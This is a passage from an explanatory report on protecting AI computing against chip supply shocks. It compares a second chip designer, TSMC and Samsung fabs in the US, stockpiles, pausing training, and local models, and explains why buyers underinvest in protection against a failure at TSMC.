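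| Remedy | Covers | Doesn't cover | Time needed | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second chip designer | Design flaws, driver faults, one designer's allocation | A halt at TSMC | Months | AI companies |
| Fabs outside Taiwan | Earthquake, blockade or war in Taiwan | Loss of EUV scanners or Korean memory | Four years or more | Foundries and taxpayers |
| Stocks | Worn-out chips, short gaps in supply | Long halts | Depends on supply | Whoever holds them |
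| Pausing training | Sudden loss of capacity, some months of shortage | Network failures | Minutes to hours | AI developers |
| Local models | Cloud outages, orders against a provider | Work that needs the best models | Weeks to months | Users |

### A second chip designer

Most of the work of moving a model to a different chip is in adapting the software, since the model's weights can be copied to any accelerator with enough memory. On Nvidia's GPUs, engineers use Nvidia's CUDA programming system and often hand-write kernels, the small programs that run the most demanding calculations. Google's TPUs rely on the XLA compiler, and Amazon's Trainium has its own compiler and kernel language. General frameworks such as PyTorch and JAX hide many of these differences, so a standard model may run on a new chip within days, but it will run slowly until engineers tune it. If it reaches only 60% of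 the speed that careful tuning would give, the company needs 67% more chips to do the same work.

Engineers also have to divide a large model among the chips in a new way. The 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack work almost as one machine, while each TPU exchanges data mainly with its neighbours in a grid. An arrangement that keeps the GPUs busy can leave the TPUs idle.

A company that changes chips then has to check that its model runs and compare the quality of its answers with those it gave on the old chips. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the same model can give different answers. In its account of its 2025 faults, Anthropic says that on TPUs, some steps in choosing the next word used more digits than others, so they could give different results for which word was most likely. When engineers rewrote the code to fix this, they exposed a separate compiler bug.

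The largest developers can clearly use chips other than Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Anthropic had Trainium2 chips equal to about 500,000 H100s at one site in Indiana, perhaps half of its total computing power, and it also rented TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. Apple trained the main model for its 2024 AI features on TPUs. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly failed to complete a training run on Huawei's chips in 2025 and went back to Nvidia's for training. None of these companies has published what the engineering cost.

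A company that has adapted its model still needs chips to run it on. Suppose it spreads a service evenly over *n* kinds of accelerator and wants to survive the loss of any one. The others have to carry the whole load, so it needs

*n* / (*n* − 1)

times its normal capacity. That is double with two kinds, 1.5 times with three and 1.33 times with four. Few companies would leave so many chips idle during a shortage, so in practice the spare capacity would have to come from research. And because the American designers share a foundry, none of this would help much if TSMC failed.

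### New fabs outside Taiwan

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020 and reached volume production there in late 2024. Later fabs are also taking years. Builders completed the second fab's structure in 2025, but TSMC still had to install machines and get them to produce working chips consistently (GeekRadar, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*, 2026). The third fab should receive its machines in September 2027 (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). TSMC started building the fifth on 4 December 2026 and gave no date for production.

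| Site | Process | State in early December 2026 | Advanced packaging in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 4 nm | In volume production | Not yet |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | Production due in the third quarter of 2027 | Not yet |
| TSMC Arizona, third fab | 2 nm and below | Production due by the end of the decade | Not yet |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2 nm | Trial runs due in December | Unknown |
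| Intel, Arizona | 18A (about 2 nm) | In volume production since late 2025 | Yes, in New Mexico |

The first Arizona fab now makes Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, but *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) reports that the GPUs still have to go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging. Foxconn and Wistron have server plants in Texas, so a GPU may cross the Pacific twice on its way there from Arizona.

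TSMC began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026. In June, it also signed a ten-year agreement with the packaging company Amkor to expand capacity in the state, according to *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona* (Chen, 2026). TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says a new fab takes two to three years to build. If the packaging plant takes as long, it will open in 2028 or 2029. The accelerators packaged there would probably still contain Korean memory.

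Once TSMC finishes its announced fabs, about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips will be in Arizona, according to the City of Phoenix. That capacity would be very useful if Taiwan's fabs stopped, but it would already be in use. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026) reports in its headline that customers had already booked all the capacity at four American fabs, three of which were not yet producing. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026. AI companies could try to buy capacity that other customers have reserved, but they would first have to qualify their designs on the new production lines.

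TSMC is also still expanding mainly in Taiwan. In October 2026 Wei told investors that it would build 13 fabs and packaging plants there over the next few years and five or six abroad, according to a transcript from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻. The foreign fabs lower TSMC's gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026, and the company expects the reduction to grow to 3 or 4 points. On the roughly $53 billion of revenue it expected for the fourth quarter, a 2-point reduction would cost about $1.1 billion and a 4-point reduction about $2.1 billion. TSMC can afford that with a gross margin of around 66%, though it will probably pass some of the cost on to customers.

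Taxpayers also pay part of the cost. Fortune (2024) reported that TSMC was due to receive $6.6 billion in grants, $5 billion in loans and a 25% tax credit for its first three Arizona fabs. TSMC puts their cost at $65 billion. If all of that qualified for the credit, the grants and the credit would cover about 35% of it. TSMC's whole Arizona plan has since grown to $265 billion.

A TSMC fab in Arizona protects against a disaster in Taiwan, but not against a defect in a process that TSMC uses in both places. Chip designers need another foundry to protect against such a defect. Samsung plans full-scale production in Taylor, Texas, in early 2027 and has invested more than $17 billion there, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026*. *Samsung's Texas fab may begin trial runs in December* (Wang, 2026) reports that Samsung was still installing and testing machines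 there in November.

Tesla has arranged for both TSMC and Samsung to make AI5, the chip for its self-driving systems. Samsung had to produce its own version of the design, which was ready by July according to *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026). Using a second foundry therefore adds the cost of a second round of engineering and testing, even when the chip does the same job. *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* (Liang, 2026) reports that Tesla's deliveries and possible orders from Broadcom, which helps design Google's TPUs, depend on yields at Samsung's Taylor fab. Samsung also makes HBM and does advanced packaging in South Korea, so it could in principle supply a whole accelerator without TSMC.

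Intel has the most complete American operation of the three. It opened a packaging plant in New Mexico in 2024 and can join processors to HBM there with small silicon bridges. Stratechery puts Intel's technology close behind TSMC's. Customers have been reluctant to use Intel because getting a chip to work on a new process takes years and a failure could ruin a product.

### What is worth storing?

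Stockpiling AI chips is expensive because they lose value quickly. If a company bought 10,000 spare chips at $40,000 each, it would tie up $400 million. If the chips lost all their value evenly over five years, the company would lose $80 million a year. Epoch AI's figures imply a similar loss in the first year. AI chips have typically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a year later the same computing power would cost about $308 million, or $92 million less.

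The company also earns nothing from the chips while they sit idle. If it could rent them out for $3 an hour each, 80% of the time, it would give up about $210 million a year in revenue, before subtracting electricity and other running costs. A stockpile can hold its value better in a shortage. GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, so chips bought the previous autumn might have kept their value or gained, but the company would still have made more by renting them out.

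A reserve of 10,000 chips would also be tiny for a large developer. If the developer has a million similar chips and normally expands that stock 2.6-fold a year, the reserve would replace less than four days of growth. Covering six months of growth would take about 610,000 chips, which would cost $24 billion and lose nearly $5 billion in value a year.

A small stock of spares makes more sense for replacing broken chips. At the fault rate Meta recorded for its H100s, a fleet of 100,000 would have about 9,000 GPU and memory faults a year, so 10,000 spares would last more than a year even if every fault were permanent. A hospital with one local server could protect it with one or two spare chips.

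Other parts of the chain are cheaper to store:

| Stock | What it protects against | How well it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Finished accelerators | A halt anywhere in production | Loses value fast |
| Unpackaged processor dies | A halt in wafer production | Loses value when the next generation arrives |
| HBM | A halt at a memory maker | Same, and it fits only some accelerators |
| Power supplies, fans, cables | Breakdowns in installed servers | Well |
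| Gallium and similar metals | Export bans | For years |
| Helium | Loss of a gas supplier | For weeks or months |

Unpackaged dies are a fairly efficient reserve, because HBM makes up about two-thirds of an accelerator's component cost and a company can buy it later. But the dies can't be made into accelerators while packaging is stopped. HBM would be a good reserve against the loss of SK Hynix or Samsung, but while memory makers are sold out, a company can build a large stock only by taking supply from others.

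Dependence on metals is the easiest to reduce. If a metal makes up 0.1% of a chipmaker's costs, a year's stock ties up money equal to only 0.1% of its annual costs. Japan has kept a national stock of rare metals since 1983. Such stocks would not make up for the loss of a fab, but they are so cheap that chipmakers have little excuse for not holding them.

### Pausing training to keep services running

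The chips that AI developers already own for research are a large reserve. Training programs regularly save their progress, so an operator can stop a run, use the same chips to serve customers, and resume training later. Suppose a run on 10,000 chips saves its progress every half hour. An unplanned stop would lose 15 minutes' work on average, or 2,500 chip-hours, worth $7,500 at $3 per chip-hour, though the delay to the new model probably costs far more.

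If a fraction *r* of a developer's computing goes to work it can pause, and its services grow *g*-fold a year, the reserve can support that growth without any new chips for

−ln(1 − *r*) / ln *g* years.

| Share that can pause | Services grow 2.6-fold a year | 3.4-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.8 months | 2.2 months | 1.2 months |
| 50% | 8.7 months | 6.8 months | 3.6 months |

Companies have done this for commercial reasons. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said the company moved computing from research to its products when demand for image generation surged in 2025. Google agreed that year with two American electricity companies to reduce machine-learning work when the grid was short of power. Computing can also move between companies. Anthropic rented Colossus 1, which xAI had been using, and gained the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, by Epoch AI's estimate. But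 that was an ordinary negotiated deal, and Anthropic could use the site because its models already ran on Nvidia's chips.

Contracts for interruptible computing are common. Cloud companies sell spare capacity at a discount and can take it back at short notice, two minutes in Amazon's case. OpenAI and Anthropic charge half price for batch requests, which they can answer at any time within 24 hours. A hospital or grid operator could buy a guaranteed right to capacity in an emergency, which the developer could honour by pausing batch work and training. Ordinary reserved capacity comes close to this, but doesn't normally put a hospital ahead of another customer who has paid for the same guarantee.

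Governments have forced companies in other industries to prioritize certain orders. In 2020 the United States used the Defense Production Act to make General Motors prioritize federal orders for ventilators. The EU's Chips Act of 2023 allows the European Commission, once governments have declared a supply crisis, to require certain chip plants to prioritize orders for critical sectors. That power covers the production of new chips but not the use of chips already installed. No government is publicly known to have ordered a developer to pause training so that hospitals could keep using AI.

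Such an order would be easiest to carry out inside one company. Moving a hospital's work to another developer's chips would require a contract, a suitable model and permission to move patients' data, and nobody could arrange all of these during an outage. Telephone companies solved a similar problem by registering emergency users in advance, and a register of critical AI users might work the same way.

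### A smaller model on the user's own machine

A local model keeps working if the provider, the network or a government cuts off a cloud service. The memory its weights need is the number of weights times the size of each. At half a byte each:

| Weights | Memory needed | Suitable machine | Realistic fallback work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | Laptop | Summarising short texts, sorting messages |
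| 30 billion | 15 GB | Computer with one good graphics card | Translation, answers from supplied documents, routine code |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | Server with eight H100s | Much of what GPT-5 did in 2025 |

A graphics card that reads 1,000 GB a second could generate at most about 67 tokens a second with a typical 30-billion-weight model, which is faster than most people read. The eight H100s have 640 GB of memory and cost about $200,000 without the rest of the server. After loading a trillion-weight model such as Kimi K2.6, they would have at most 140 GB left for conversations. If the server uses one byte for each number it stores about a conversation, that is enough memory for about 500 users at once with 8,000-token requests, or about 30 with 128,000-token requests, though the server might be too slow for 500. At two bytes per number, there is room for half as many users.

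A clinic that runs small models on its own server could keep dictation, translation and summaries running during an outage. A software company that depends on agents working through large amounts of code would lose much more, because small models make more mistakes over long tasks and a single server can't run many such sessions at once. A general model isn't a safe substitute for a specialised program, such as one that marks suspected strokes on scans. These programs are often small enough to run locally, but the hospital needs a licence and a version that regulators have approved.

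The user pays for the server, its electricity and the staff who keep it ready. Spread over five years, the eight H100s cost about $40,000 a year. Ten hospitals could share them for $4,000 a year each, but all ten would need the server in the same hour if a large provider had an outage.

### Why buyers insure too little

Suppose a second source would cost an AI company $10 million a year. Each year there is a 2% chance of a failure that would cost the company $300 million and its customers $900 million. The second source would save the company $6 million a year on average, so the company refuses to pay for it, even though its customers would save another $18 million. The customers could offer to share the cost, but thousands of small ones can't easily negotiate together, and many don't know which chips they depend on.

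Competition also discourages companies from preparing for a shortage. A company that pays for protection has higher costs every year than rivals that don't. If TSMC stops supplying chips, they all lose supply at once, so an unprepared company may lose little ground to its rivals. The chance to earn a lot during a shortage is an incentive to prepare, but a company has less reason to build a reserve if it expects the government to seize the reserve or cap the company's prices. A law that gives hospitals priority should therefore include payment for the companies whose chips the hospitals use.

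Stratechery sees the same reluctance towards new foundries and thinks companies are unlikely to pay for insurance against a war that may never happen. To become good alternatives to TSMC, Samsung and Intel need large early customers, but those customers would take most of the risk, while everyone else would benefit from the stronger competition. Tesla's contract with Samsung is worth $16.5 billion through 2033, or roughly $2 billion a year. TSMC expected more than 25 times as much revenue in a single quarter.

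TSMC also has good reason to build cautiously, since an empty fab costs nearly as much as a full one. Its capital spending hardly grew between 2021 and 2024. Stratechery argues that this pushed the risk onto cloud companies, which later had too few chips to meet demand, and that only the threat of losing business to a rival would make TSMC build much faster.

Buyers already spend heavily on diversification. Google and Amazon have developed their own accelerators, OpenAI has ordered chips from AMD and Broadcom, and Anthropic uses three kinds of chips. TSMC has also increased its spending on new capacity and equipment, from $41 billion in 2025 to a planned $60–64 billion in 2026, above the $52–56 billion it had announced in January. Wei said in October that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others, which suggests that rivals are starting to push TSMC to expand, as Stratechery wanted.

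But buyers have spent mostly on protection against problems that would hurt them individually, such as Nvidia's high prices or a small allocation of its chips. They have spent much less on protection against a failure at TSMC, which would hurt their rivals too. One would expect this if each company counted only its own losses. The Arizona fabs are the main exception, and they have had large subsidies and years of political pressure behind them. Even Terafab, a chip plant that Elon Musk is planning, may not add an independent foundry, because TSMC is discussing whether it could use the plant's capacity, and Wei insists that TSMC would have to run it.
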